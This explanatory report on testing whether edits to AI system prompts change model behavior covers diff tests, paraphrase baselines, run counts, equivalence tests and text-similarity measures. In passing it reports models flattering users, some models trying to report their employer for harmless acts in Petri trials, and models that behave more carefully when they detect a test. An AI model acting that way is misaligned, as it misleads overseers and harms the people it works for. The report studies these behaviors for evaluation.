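- **Claude Sonnet 5** wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested on six days in September. On the same days it gave a different date for the end of its training data, so Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
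- **Claude Opus 5** turned more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At one of its settings, the share of actions that it scored as zero rose from 0.3% to 8%. Nothing in the app or in the model's description of itself gave this away.

Nobody has shown that prompt edits caused any of these. Mistral's documentation doesn't name the model behind the new interface, so a new model is an obvious alternative explanation. Vasilyev found only one version of Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5, dated July 24, well before the odd week.

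That check is weak because published prompts may omit most of a model's instructions. Patsakis and colleagues compared the official prompts for five earlier Claude models with leaked versions. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with most of the additional text covering tools and procedures. The leaked files may contain errors, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic could edit most of a prompt without changing the published text. The 11 lines appended to Grok's prompt were also outside the published version.

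An outsider who suspects that a company has edited a model's instructions often can't go back and check. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its early answers about abortion, while Grok 4.3 took one with 34% of strongly liberal users at the first question. The comparison doesn't show why the answers changed, and it can't be repeated because Grok 3 is no longer available.

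Publishing the whole prompt helps, but it doesn't by itself show whether a change in wording changed the AI's behavior. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps people reflect on their careers. After participants in one study found the agent repetitive, the researchers rewrote its system prompt for the next study, kept the same model, and documented both versions. The old prompt cast the agent as a "career reflection facilitator" that had to collect at least 15 responses per session, and the new one made it a looser "conversation partner". But the second study also had different participants, so any difference in the agent's behavior could have come from them. Giving the old prompt to a random half of the new participants would have separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the participants.

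## How to test two versions for a difference in behavior

A *behavioral diff test* runs the same model on the same inputs under the old and new instructions, changing nothing else, and compares what the model does. Some difference almost always appears, so the tester has to know how much of it could come from chance or from rewording that keeps the meaning, and how many runs it takes to detect a small change.

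### The steps

Suppose the parcel company wants to test edit D, which turns "may share" into "should share" in the line about the customer's address.

1. Before running anything, decide what to measure and how much change is acceptable. The company might accept a change of 3 percentage points in how often the assistant resolves a request, but only 0.1 points in how often it gives a stranger someone's address.
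2. Choose inputs that the edited line should affect, inputs near its boundary, and inputs it should leave alone. Here these could be couriers who can't find a house, callers who say they are couriers but don't know the parcel number, and customers asking about refunds.
3. Run the same model under both prompts on every input, several times, with the same settings.
4. Score all the replies by one rule, without telling the scorer which prompt produced them.
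5. Compare the difference with two baselines: the old prompt run against itself, and the old prompt against harmless rewordings of it.
6. Compare the difference and its margin of error with the tolerance. For each group of inputs, call the edit cosmetic, substantive or undecided.

Testers set the tolerance before they see the results, because people who have already seen a 4-point drop can easily persuade themselves that the limit was always 5.

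The refund questions belong in the test because an edit can affect behavior it doesn't mention, as happened with the length limit that passed Claude Code's initial testing. The dubious callers matter even more because an assistant that helps couriers more readily may also become easier to fool.

It's better to alternate between the two prompts than to run the old one on Monday and the new one on Friday. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and a change on Wednesday would look like an effect of the new wording.

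A simple program can check whether a reply contains the address, but judging whether a reply was helpful takes a person or another language model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing AI agents, notes that using a model as a judge adds a second source of randomness. The judge's mistakes also make the measured difference smaller. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones, a real fall in success from 80% to 77% appears as a fall from 74% to 71.6%.

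A cosmetic edit has to keep behavior within tolerance on every input, but no company can run thousands of tests on each input. A workable compromise is to apply the tolerance to groups of inputs, then rerun the individual inputs where behavior changed most. Those inputs should be judged only on the new runs, because the largest of several hundred changes is usually partly due to chance.

### What mere rewording does

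*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when the researchers swapped the gender, and 14.1% when they kept the gender and reworded one sentence instead. Chance could easily explain the difference between these rates, so the 14.9% is not good evidence of gender bias.

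A model with 70 billion parameters was steadier. It changed 7.4% of its answers when the gender changed and 6.0% when a sentence changed, a small but statistically significant difference. Without the rewording baseline, the smaller model would have looked twice as biased as the larger one, although only the larger one changed its answers more often for gender than for rewording.

Any edit changes the words as well as the meaning, and a model may react to either. A paraphrase changes only the words, so it works like a placebo in a drug trial. For each question *i*, let *pᵢ* be the original, *p′ᵢ* the version with the edit under study and *p″ᵢ* the paraphrase, and let *d* measure how far the model's answers to two versions differ. Then

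Δᵢ = *d*(*pᵢ*, *p′ᵢ*) − *d*(*pᵢ*, *p″ᵢ*)

is the extra change that the edit causes. The null hypothesis is that the average of Δᵢ is zero or less, meaning that the edit moves the model no more than the paraphrase does. The researchers reject it only if the average is far enough above zero, given how much Δᵢ varies between questions.

The comparison is fair only if the two edits are about the same size. On one yes-or-no question about patients, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a model's answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times to write a paraphrase whose share was within half a percentage point of that. In one case, swapping the gender changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".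 If no attempt came close enough, they kept the nearest one that didn't exceed the target.

### Why flips miss small shifts

The share of answers that change, or *flip rate*, ignores any shift that leaves the model's preferred answer the same. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the probabilities behind the answers. If *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for each possible answer under two wordings, and *M* is the average of the two, then

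JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The model's preferred answer is still "yes", so this doesn't count as a flip, but the divergence is 0.021. A rewording that lowers the probability from 55% to 45% does count as a flip, although the divergence is only 0.007. In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the effect size, the divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

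### Five results out of 120

The researchers then applied their method to an earlier study that had concluded that language models making medical decisions were sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. The earlier study used 100 patient descriptions and asked three questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests. It tested four edits to the descriptions, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colorful language such as "really" and exclamation marks.

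Two models and five ways of measuring change brought the total to 120 tests. After correction for multiple tests, only five showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, all with colorful language and the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colorful language than with the paraphrase.

Even those five need some caution. Colorful language often changed more than half of a description's tokens, and GPT-5.2 frequently couldn't write a paraphrase that changed as many. The baseline paraphrases therefore changed slightly too few tokens, which biases the test toward finding an effect. Most of the shortfalls were small, though, so they probably don't explain the result.

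The method found so few differences that it might have been too strict, so the researchers also tested it on an edit that should change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline. As expected, making the patient a year older had almost no effect on answers to the same question.

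The samples were small, with only 100 descriptions. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too strict. So when the method finds no effect, the edit may still have one that is too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

### Using the baseline on a system prompt

Each medical question had its own paraphrase, so the quirks of particular wordings averaged out. A system prompt is the same for every input, so one rewording of it is only one example of a harmless rewording, however many courier messages the company runs. If the company writes 19 faithful rewordings and edit D is no different from them, D still has a 1 in 20 chance of changing behavior more than all of them.

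Each rewording should replace only one word, as D does, for example "can" for "may" or "client's" for "customer's". A nine-word line won't supply 19 of these, so some will have to come from nearby lines about addresses. People should check that each rewording keeps the original meaning, and it would be sensible to drop any that even a minority of reviewers question, as the evidence committee did.

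Jensen-Shannon divergence is normally calculated from the model's own probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models and mean little for a long reply. The company can instead sort replies into categories, such as "gives the address", "refuses" and "asks for the parcel number", and compare each category's share of replies over many runs of each prompt. These shares will rarely be exactly the same in two batches of runs, even under the same prompt, so the procedure also compares two batches from the old prompt.

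Running the old prompt against itself measures only run-to-run variation, so a test also needs a paraphrase baseline. In an additional analysis, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each medical prompt and looked for effects larger than run-to-run variation. They found such effects in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Part of the drop from 14 to two may come from other differences between the two tests.

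The baseline helps explain a change in behavior, but a change close to the baseline can still be unacceptable. If seemingly harmless rewordings change 14% of an assistant's answers and an edit changes 15%, both changes are substantive under any reasonable tolerance, and the company's prompt is fragile.

The direction of a change also matters. A paraphrase might shift the assistant toward giving out addresses in 7% of conversations and away from it in another 7%, while edit D shifted it toward giving them out in all 14%. Flip rate and divergence don't distinguish these cases. When Yang and colleagues had a model decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses, swapping the person's gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But a test that took direction into account found that changing a man to a woman clearly lowered the odds of "professor"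 on average. A company that knows which direction would be harmful should test for a shift in that direction.

### How many runs it takes

If *r* is the success rate under the old prompt and *r′* the rate under the new one, the number of independent runs needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*(1 − *r*) + *r′*(1 − *r′*)] / (*r* − *r′*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when behavior hasn't changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371, the denominator is 0.0009, and *n* is about 2,940.

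| Fall in success rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,580 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A tester who tries a handful of messages will notice only an edit that changes the assistant's behavior drastically. Using the judge described earlier, which was right 90% of the time, would raise the number of runs needed from 2,940 to about 5,400.

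If only a fall would matter, a one-sided test cuts the figure to about 2,320. Bhardwaj uses a test of this kind.

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 2,940 runs of each version would cost at least $29,000. His own experiments used much simpler tasks and averaged about three cents a run. At that rate, the same test would cost about $175.

### Pairing the inputs

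The 2,940 assumes that the two sets of runs have nothing in common, as if each prompt had received different courier messages. If both prompts get the same messages, the tester can concentrate on the ones where the results differ. Let *b* be the share of inputs on which only the old prompt succeeds and *c* the share on which only the new one does. The fall is then *b* − *c*, and the number of inputs needed is

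*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

If the two prompts produce different behavior on 10% of inputs (6.5% one way and 3.5% the other), detecting a 3-point fall takes about 865 inputs, each run once under each prompt. If the behavior differs on only 5% of inputs, detecting the same fall takes about 430.

Pairing saves runs because some inputs are easy under both prompts and others are hard under both. If every input had the same 80% chance of success on each run, the prompts' results would differ on about 34% of inputs, and the company would again need 2,940.

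A real edit shows the benefit of a paired test. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source coding agent on 500 programming issues before and after its developers revised the instructions for submitting finished work. The share of issues it resolved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, a net loss of 29 issues. If the results are treated as two unrelated samples, the fall narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. But both versions attempted the same issues, and in a paired test the fall is significant if fewer than 219 issues changed outcome in either direction. Two unrelated sets of results with these success rates would disagree on about 250 issues, and two runs of one agent on the same issues should disagree on far fewer, so the fall is probably real.

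Repeating an input is cheaper than writing a new one, but it helps only up to a point. With *m* inputs and *k* runs of each under both prompts, the uncertainty in the average effect is

variance = *V*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)

where *V* is how much the edit's true effect varies between inputs and *W* is the run-to-run variation under the two prompts combined. More runs shrink only the second term. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across inputs, reliably detecting an average fall of 3 points takes at least 349 different inputs, even with unlimited runs of each.

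The company can also save runs by stopping early. Checking an ordinary test after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces many false alarms, but a *sequential test* allows repeated checking. After each run, it updates a score for how much better one hypothesis fits the results than the other, and it stops when the score crosses a limit set beforehand. Bhardwaj's formulas imply that a sequential test needs about 54 runs on average to decide whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs.

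In one set of experiments, the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100, a 78% reduction. But the agents succeeded on every run, so the test reached its stopping threshold as fast as it could. It would need more runs for an agent that sometimes fails.

### Rare behavior

An assistant may resolve 80% of requests but give an address to a stranger only once in several thousand conversations. If the true rate of an event is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that a tester who sees no events in *n* runs can rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

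Seeing no wrongly disclosed addresses in 300 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. If the company handles 100,000 such conversations a month, it could still wrongly disclose about 1,000 addresses in that time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no wrong disclosures.

Looking for harder inputs is usually better than adding more runs of easy ones. A caller who knows half of the delivery details and keeps pushing is more likely to expose a weakness than a polite courier. The failure rate on such calls will overstate the rate among ordinary customers, but comparing the two prompts can still show which one makes the AI easier to fool.

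### Showing that two versions are the same

Suppose the company runs each prompt 100 times and gets 80 successes with the old one and 77 with the new one. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that the edit had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 8, and a test of this size would miss a true fall of 3 points more than nine times out of ten.

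The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, so the tester needs evidence that it is smaller. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two tests at the 5% level, one for a harmful fall and one for an excessive rise. The table uses a tolerance of 3 points and assumes independent runs.

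| Runs per version | Success, old → new | 90% interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% → 77% | −12.6 to +6.6 points | Undecided |
| 3,000 | 80% → 79% | −2.7 to +0.7 | Cosmetic |
| 3,000 | 80% → 74% | −7.8 to −4.2 | Substantive |
| 30,000 | 80% → 79% | −1.5 to −0.5 | Cosmetic |

The fall in the last row is almost certainly real and would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but it is too small to matter by the company's own standard. With a large enough sample, nearly every edit has a detectable effect, so statistical significance alone can't separate cosmetic edits from substantive ones.

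Showing that two prompts perform equally well takes about as many runs as finding a difference. If both prompts truly succeed 80% of the time, the company needs about 3,045 independent runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that their success rates are within 3 percentage points of each other. If it only needs to rule out a drop of that size, about 2,200 runs of each are enough. Pairing reduces these numbers too.

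Bhardwaj also uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In one of his examples, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%, the verdict is inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, which is also 90%, it just passes.

His rule for comparing two versions is looser than an equivalence test. The new version passes if the fall isn't statistically significant and the test had enough runs for a good chance of detecting the smallest fall that matters. With about 2,320 runs of each version, the new version could pass with an observed fall of 1.9 points from 80%, even though the data would still be compatible with a true fall of almost 4 points.

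### Looking for changes nobody predicted

These calculations only work if the tester knows what to count. OpenAI's required tests in April 2025 didn't measure flattery, so running them more times would not have revealed it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that proposes possible differences itself and then checks them.

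The system groups a large collection of prompts by topic and collects free-form answers from both versions. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. A second model is given this hypothesis, along with answers to prompts that the first model was not shown. It scores how well each answer fits the hypothesis's description of each version, without being told which version wrote the answer. The system keeps the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two versions, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

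Someone who reads 20 pairs of answers can always find some pattern in them, so the pattern has to be tested on unseen prompts. Rereading the same 20 pairs can't show whether it is more than a coincidence.

In their first trial, which resembled editing a system prompt, the researchers added an instruction that gave a Gemini model one of 36 personas, then tested whether the system could find what had changed. It identified the persona in every run, using prompts that weren't about the persona. On average, 65% of the topics led to a hypothesis that matched it.

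Pope and colleagues also found unplanned effects. After researchers rewrote ten individual facts inside a small Llama model, its responses kept drifting into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the ten facts concerned Albania's capital. The model's answers to a standard set of yes-or-no questions about its personality barely changed.

The system can only find differences that its prompts bring out. In a test on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, prompts about personality produced no confirmed differences, while prompts about people and other named subjects showed that answers had become vaguer and less accurate. The researchers also warn that the system can miss rare failures. A persona is easy to detect because it affects nearly every reply, but edit D might change only conversations with couriers, so the parcel company would have to supply those conversations itself.

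At about nine cents per hypothesis, the search is cheap enough to run on most edits. But the confirmed hypotheses tend to combine several differences, and a confirmed difference isn't necessarily harmful, so the company still has to measure each worrying difference separately and compare it with the tolerance.

### Fingerprints of an agent's behavior

An agent can reach the same result in a new way, perhaps by calling more tools or recovering from more errors. Bhardwaj summarizes each run as a *behavioral fingerprint* of 14 numbers, which cover the tools used, the number and kinds of steps, the length of the output, errors and cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

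*T*² = [*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)] (*f̄*₁ − *f̄*₂)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f̄*₁ − *f̄*₂)

Here *f̄*₁ and *f̄*₂ are the average fingerprints, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs, and *S* describes how the 14 numbers normally vary together. A shift counts for more if it is in a number that is usually stable.

Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, while tests of success or failure detected none. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because every agent succeeded on every run, so tests of success could not have shown a difference. The experiment also didn't introduce any known fault, so nobody can tell how many of the fingerprint detections were false alarms. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same result as 79%.

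The paper's claim of a 100% cost saving has a similar problem, because the saving comes from analyzing records of earlier runs, and a new prompt has none. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a changed agent requires running it.

Fingerprints are still worth adding because they can flag a change in how an agent works before it affects the results. But they will also flag every intended change. If a company tells its agent to write less, the fingerprint will register the shorter output but can't show whether the work got worse.

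### Choosing which tests to rerun

A company with thousands of tests can't rerun all of them after every small edit. Muse and colleagues tried to predict which ones an edit would affect. Their system, CASPER, sorts tests into small groups with similar agent behavior and mostly the same outcome. After an edit, it runs one to four tests from each group, compares the new logs with the old ones, and ranks the groups by how likely it is that the agent now does worse on them.

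For the edit to the submission instructions, the 500 programming issues formed 52 groups, and results got worse in 28 of them. The developers' other edit changed how the agent issued commands, and the share of issues it resolved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. Even so, results got worse in 12 of 60 groups, which a team looking only at the overall score would have missed.

Some of the groups that got worse probably did so by chance. Many contained only five or six issues, and one more failure was enough for a group to count as worse. CASPER also forms groups from the old results, so that most contain nearly all successes or nearly all failures. A group with a perfect record can only stay the same or get worse. Running the old prompt again would show how many groups get worse without any edit.

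For the two prompt edits, CASPER's ranking was 27% to 49% better than a random order at finding the groups of tests that got worse, on a measure averaged over different testing budgets. But random order is a weak baseline, and running four tests from each of the 52 groups uses 208 of the 500 tests. The study covered only programming tasks, and the method needs detailed logs of earlier runs. It is a reasonable way to decide which tests to run first, but an important failure could still be among the tests it leaves until last.

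### Automated auditors and models that notice tests

Fixed lists of inputs also miss problems that develop over a long conversation. Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools Anthropic released in 2025, use language models to hold such conversations. With Petri, a tester writes a short description of a situation. An auditing model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judging model scores the transcript. Bloom starts from one behavior, such as flattery, generates many situations that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears.

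Petri is better suited to exploring how a model behaves, while Bloom is better for measuring how often a particular behavior occurs. In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, on 14 models, some models tried to report their employer for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. To check Bloom, Anthropic used system prompts to give a model ten unusual habits, one at a time. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine cases, and in the tenth the normal model already had the habit. This resembles a test of prompt edits, although Anthropic wrote those prompts to produce a noticeable habit.

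To compare two prompts, a company would give the auditor the same starting situations with each prompt. The auditor adapts to what the assistant says, so the two conversations soon diverge. Part of the difference in scores will therefore come from the auditor, which makes repeated runs even more necessary than with fixed inputs.

A model may also detect that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would with a customer. If it does so under both prompts, the test can miss a difference that would appear in real conversations. The edit may also change how often the model treats a conversation as a test. For example, if an assistant refuses more requests after a line about an unlikely emergency is added, the line may have made it more cautious or made the conversation look staged.

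Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the replies that follow such remarks with the rest, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Replaying real customer messages, with personal details replaced, makes the test harder to recognize. The most realistic test is to give the new prompt to a small random share of real users while the rest keep the old one. Because this exposes some customers to any fault in the new prompt, it should wait until the edit has passed the other tests.

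## Whether text similarity predicts behavioral change

A behavioral test can take thousands of runs, while computing a similarity score takes less than a second. If edits that kept a prompt's text similar reliably left the model's behavior unchanged, a company could skip most of its tests. Few researchers have checked this, which requires measuring both how similar two prompts are and how differently a model behaves when given each one.

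### Five wordings for one judge

The most direct evidence comes from AI judges, models that score other models' answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each of a set of existing judge prompts. One prompt asked "Is the response understandable?", and a rewording asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models scored the same material under the original wording and all four rewordings. With 33 combinations of dataset and judging task, this made 825 conditions (33 × 5 × 5).

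The wordings in each set had embedding similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, although their average Jaccard word overlap was only 0.38. The researchers measured how often the judgments matched with *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs of judgments that match, and *P*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. When yes and no answers are equally common, 94.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.89, and 62% gives 0.24.

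| Who judged | Instructions | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature near 0 | Same prompt, five runs | 0.89 |
| People | Reworded | 0.80 |
| Models, temperature near 0 | Reworded | 0.24 or 0.40 |
| Models, temperature 0.7 | Same prompt, five runs | 0.39 |

The paper reports an overall figure of 0.24 for reworded prompts, but its breakdown by model and task averages 0.40. Both are far below the 0.89 for a fixed prompt. The human figure of 0.80 comes from ten annotators who rated 650 items under the same wordings. It may overstate their agreement, because their ratings scored only 0.63 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. But earlier studies also found that rewording lowered human agreement by only about 0.1.

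Embedding similarity didn't predict which wordings would agree. Agreement ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, and its correlation with similarity was −0.11 (*p* = 0.157). The rank correlation was −0.15 (*p* = 0.022), which would mean that more similar wordings agreed slightly less. It was the only statistically significant correlation of the six, so it is weak evidence of a real negative relationship.

Subasic and colleagues also examined features of the wording, such as the role given to the judge, the layout of the criteria and the length of the prompt, but none consistently correlated with agreement. Strict instructions about the output format seemed to improve agreement, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers held the other features fixed.

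The effect of the rewordings depended on the measure. When judges ranked four models on factual questions, the models' positions changed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, but on one dialogue test they never changed. On three datasets with human ratings, scores from the original wording and the best wording differed by at most 0.02 in their correlation with those ratings.

### What a correlation of −0.11 can show

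All of the prompt pairs were very similar, and a narrow range can hide a real relationship. If *R* is the correlation over a wide range and *u* is the spread of similarity in the study divided by the spread over the wide range, the study should find a correlation of about

*r* = *Ru* / √(1 − *R*² + *R*²*u*²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that similarity and agreement have a correlation of 0.6 across all kinds of edits, and that similarity has a standard deviation of 0.15 overall but only 0.01 in the study. The study's *r* would then be about 0.05. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take about 3,100 pairs of prompts, more than the study had, so its result can't show that similarity is useless over a wider range.

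This is still a problem for a company that wants to use similarity to approve edits. Successive drafts of a prompt usually score within the same narrow range near the top of the scale, where agreement varied from good to no better than chance.

Run-to-run variation also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers compared wordings at a temperature near 0, where agreement between runs of a fixed prompt was 0.89, so randomness can't explain most of the drop. But at temperature 0.7, agreement was just as low with an unchanged prompt as it was across wordings. Many of the judgments may therefore have been close calls, which a rewording can flip at a temperature near 0 even if it shifts the model's probabilities only slightly. Running each wording repeatedly at a higher temperature would show how large the shifts were.

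The rewordings also may not all have meant the same thing. On average, people who compared the prompts rated them 76 out of 100 on whether they asked for the same evaluation. For example, a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could reasonably be stricter when asked whether it is "easy to comprehend" than whether it is "understandable."

Judge prompts are also shorter than system prompts, and the judge outputs only a score, so any change matters. In a long system prompt, other lines may compensate for a reworded line, and most replies won't depend on that line. The study is closer to the judging step in Constitutional AI than to the use of a system prompt.

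### When similarity does work

Embedding similarity can be useful over a wider range. Some services save money by storing old answers and reusing them when a new question is similar enough. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) tested cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9 and chose 0.8, at which more than 97% of the reused answers suited the new question. *MeanCache* (2024) found that the best cutoff depended on the embedding model and was 0.78 for one model.

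These systems mostly have to separate questions on different subjects, which embeddings do well. Two drafts of the courier line are about the same subject even if one permits what the other forbids, so their embeddings may be similar. The difference is harder to detect in long prompts, because the text they share can dominate the embedding. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) notes that a large common system message can make even unrelated prompts look similar.

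The size of an embedding shift can also be a poor guide to what an edit did. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 12,000 instructions in several ways, producing 132,000 prompts including the originals. Typos and irregular spacing moved the embedding most, by an average of 0.36. Adding hedges such as "roughly" and conditional clauses moved it least, by about 0.07. A reviewer would usually want to see the hedges first, because they can loosen a requirement, while typos rarely change what the writer is asking for.

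Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, compared distance with behavior on a much larger scale. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by changing one token. For 255,000 pairs of messages per model, they measured how much the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply differed between the two. The rank correlation between this difference and the cosine distance between the messages was 0.21 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.15 for GPT-2-small, so distance had very little predictive value.

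This study doesn't settle the question for system prompts. The researchers edited the user's message, not the system prompt, tested two tiny models, and looked only at the start of the reply. They calculated distance from the tokens' own vectors rather than a sentence embedding. Because every edit changed one or two tokens, the distances again covered a narrow range.

They also built a distance measure from the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. When they computed it step by step from one message to the other, the correlation rose to 0.84 for Qwen and 0.91 for GPT-2. But this takes six special passes through the model for each pair, while running the edited message takes one ordinary pass and gives the exact answer. A version that needs less compute, using only the original message, predicted the effects of edits on Qwen no better than plain distance did.

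### Real edits with measured effects

To settle the question, researchers would need a large set of real edits to system prompts, from trivial to drastic, with the change in behavior measured for each. No such public collection appears to exist. The closest is a set of edits to *Agent Skills*, files of instructions that a coding agent loads when a task needs them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,608 pairs of old and new versions from public software projects for *Agent Skill Evolution*. They built 396 test requests from rules that the new versions added, and used a program to check whether each answer followed the rule, for example by using a required command.

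| Edit | Change in the share of answers that follow the rule |
|---|---|
| Added rule that names something new to the file | +0.51 to +0.66 |
| Added rule that names something already in the file | +0.08 |
| Deleted rule | −0.27 to −0.33 |
| Changes to prose or examples only | +0.02 |
| Unrelated text, as long as the real edit's net growth | None detected |

Although the rows come from partly different models and requests, the content of an edit clearly mattered far more than the amount of text added. Part of the gap between the top two rows may exist because models already followed the second kind of rule 61% of the time, which left less room to improve.

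The test measured only whether the models still followed a rule that the edit hadn't changed. It would not have detected a change in tone, so the figure for prose doesn't show that such edits are cosmetic.

The set also leaves out many of the edits that worry prompt reviewers. The researchers needed rules that a program could check, and their filter kept only 17% of the candidates, dropping a disproportionate number of prohibitions and conditional rules. But the data are public, so anyone could add similarity scores and compare them with the measured effects.

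Other collections have only part of what is needed. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) labels reworded questions by whether a model answered them correctly, but it doesn't cover standing instructions. The altered coding exercises that Ismailov and Asanova published have a similar limitation. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) studies how developers revise real prompts, starting from a collection of 61,448, but many of those are fragments that a program assembles later, so a researcher can't run them as they are.

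### Comparing the two approaches

| | Text similarity | Behavioral diff test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per edit | Almost nothing | To detect a fall from 80% to 77%, about $175 for simple tasks and $29,000 or more for complex agents |
| Misses | Reversals, changed numbers, "must" turned into "should" | Behavior that the inputs don't bring out, and effects too rare or small for the number of runs |
| False alarms | Faithful rewrites in new words | Chance differences, especially when the team measures many things |
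| Explanation | A score gives none, but a diff shows the changed words | Shows which replies changed, but finding the words responsible takes ablation |
| Use before training a model | Works on any draft | Can test a judge that reads the draft, but not the model that the draft will help train |

The biggest difference between behavioral tests and similarity scores is that a team can make a behavioral test more sensitive by running it more times and using better inputs. With a similarity score, a team can only adjust the cutoff, and no cutoff worked well in Frias's test.

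Text comparison has a clear advantage for constitutions, because a company can compare two drafts before training a model on either. A list of changed words or meanings is much more useful here than a similarity score. A reviewer who learns that a draft turned a duty into a ban can judge whether the change was intentional, even without knowing how the next model will behave.

### Flagging the words that carry the rules

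A company can also use the text to choose which edits to test. A diff finds the changed words, and a simple program can flag an edit if it adds, removes or replaces any of these:

- negations, such as "not", "never" and "without"
- numbers, dates and units
- words of permission and obligation, such as "may", "should" and "must"
- exceptions and limits, such as "unless", "except" and "only"
- statements of priority, such as "takes precedence over"

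On the courier line, this rule flags every edit except A, the bullet point. It flags B for adding "not", D for changing "may" to "should", and C, the paraphrase, for replacing "may" with "can". The flag on C may well be a false alarm, but unlike the similarity scores, the rule doesn't rank C as more suspicious than the ban in B.

Cavanagh and colleagues' results give some support for paying attention to small words. Replacing a function word, such as a preposition or pronoun, changed the models' output more than other replacements did. On Qwen, the median shift was 0.40 for function words, 0.21 for changes of word ending and 0.34 for everything else. Part of this difference is an artifact, because the replacements included translations. Changing "you" to "Vous" made the model reply in French, and few people would make that edit by accident. On GPT-2, where the replacements included no such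 translations, the gap was smaller, with medians of 0.27, 0.20 and 0.22 respectively.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest also flagging any command, file or tool that the old text didn't mention. This flag is as easy to automate as the others and has better evidence behind it, because such additions had a large measured effect on every model tested.

Flags of this kind can miss a lot. Wang and colleagues used a program to sort lines by type, and it found only 18% of the lines with a "must" or "never" rule and 19% of the conditional ones. One reason may be that it gave each line a single type, based largely on layout. Searching for the words should do better, but it would still miss "Keep the address private", which bans something without using a negation or a word like "must". It would also miss most instructions about tone. The length limit in Claude Code would have been flagged, but only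 because it contained a number.

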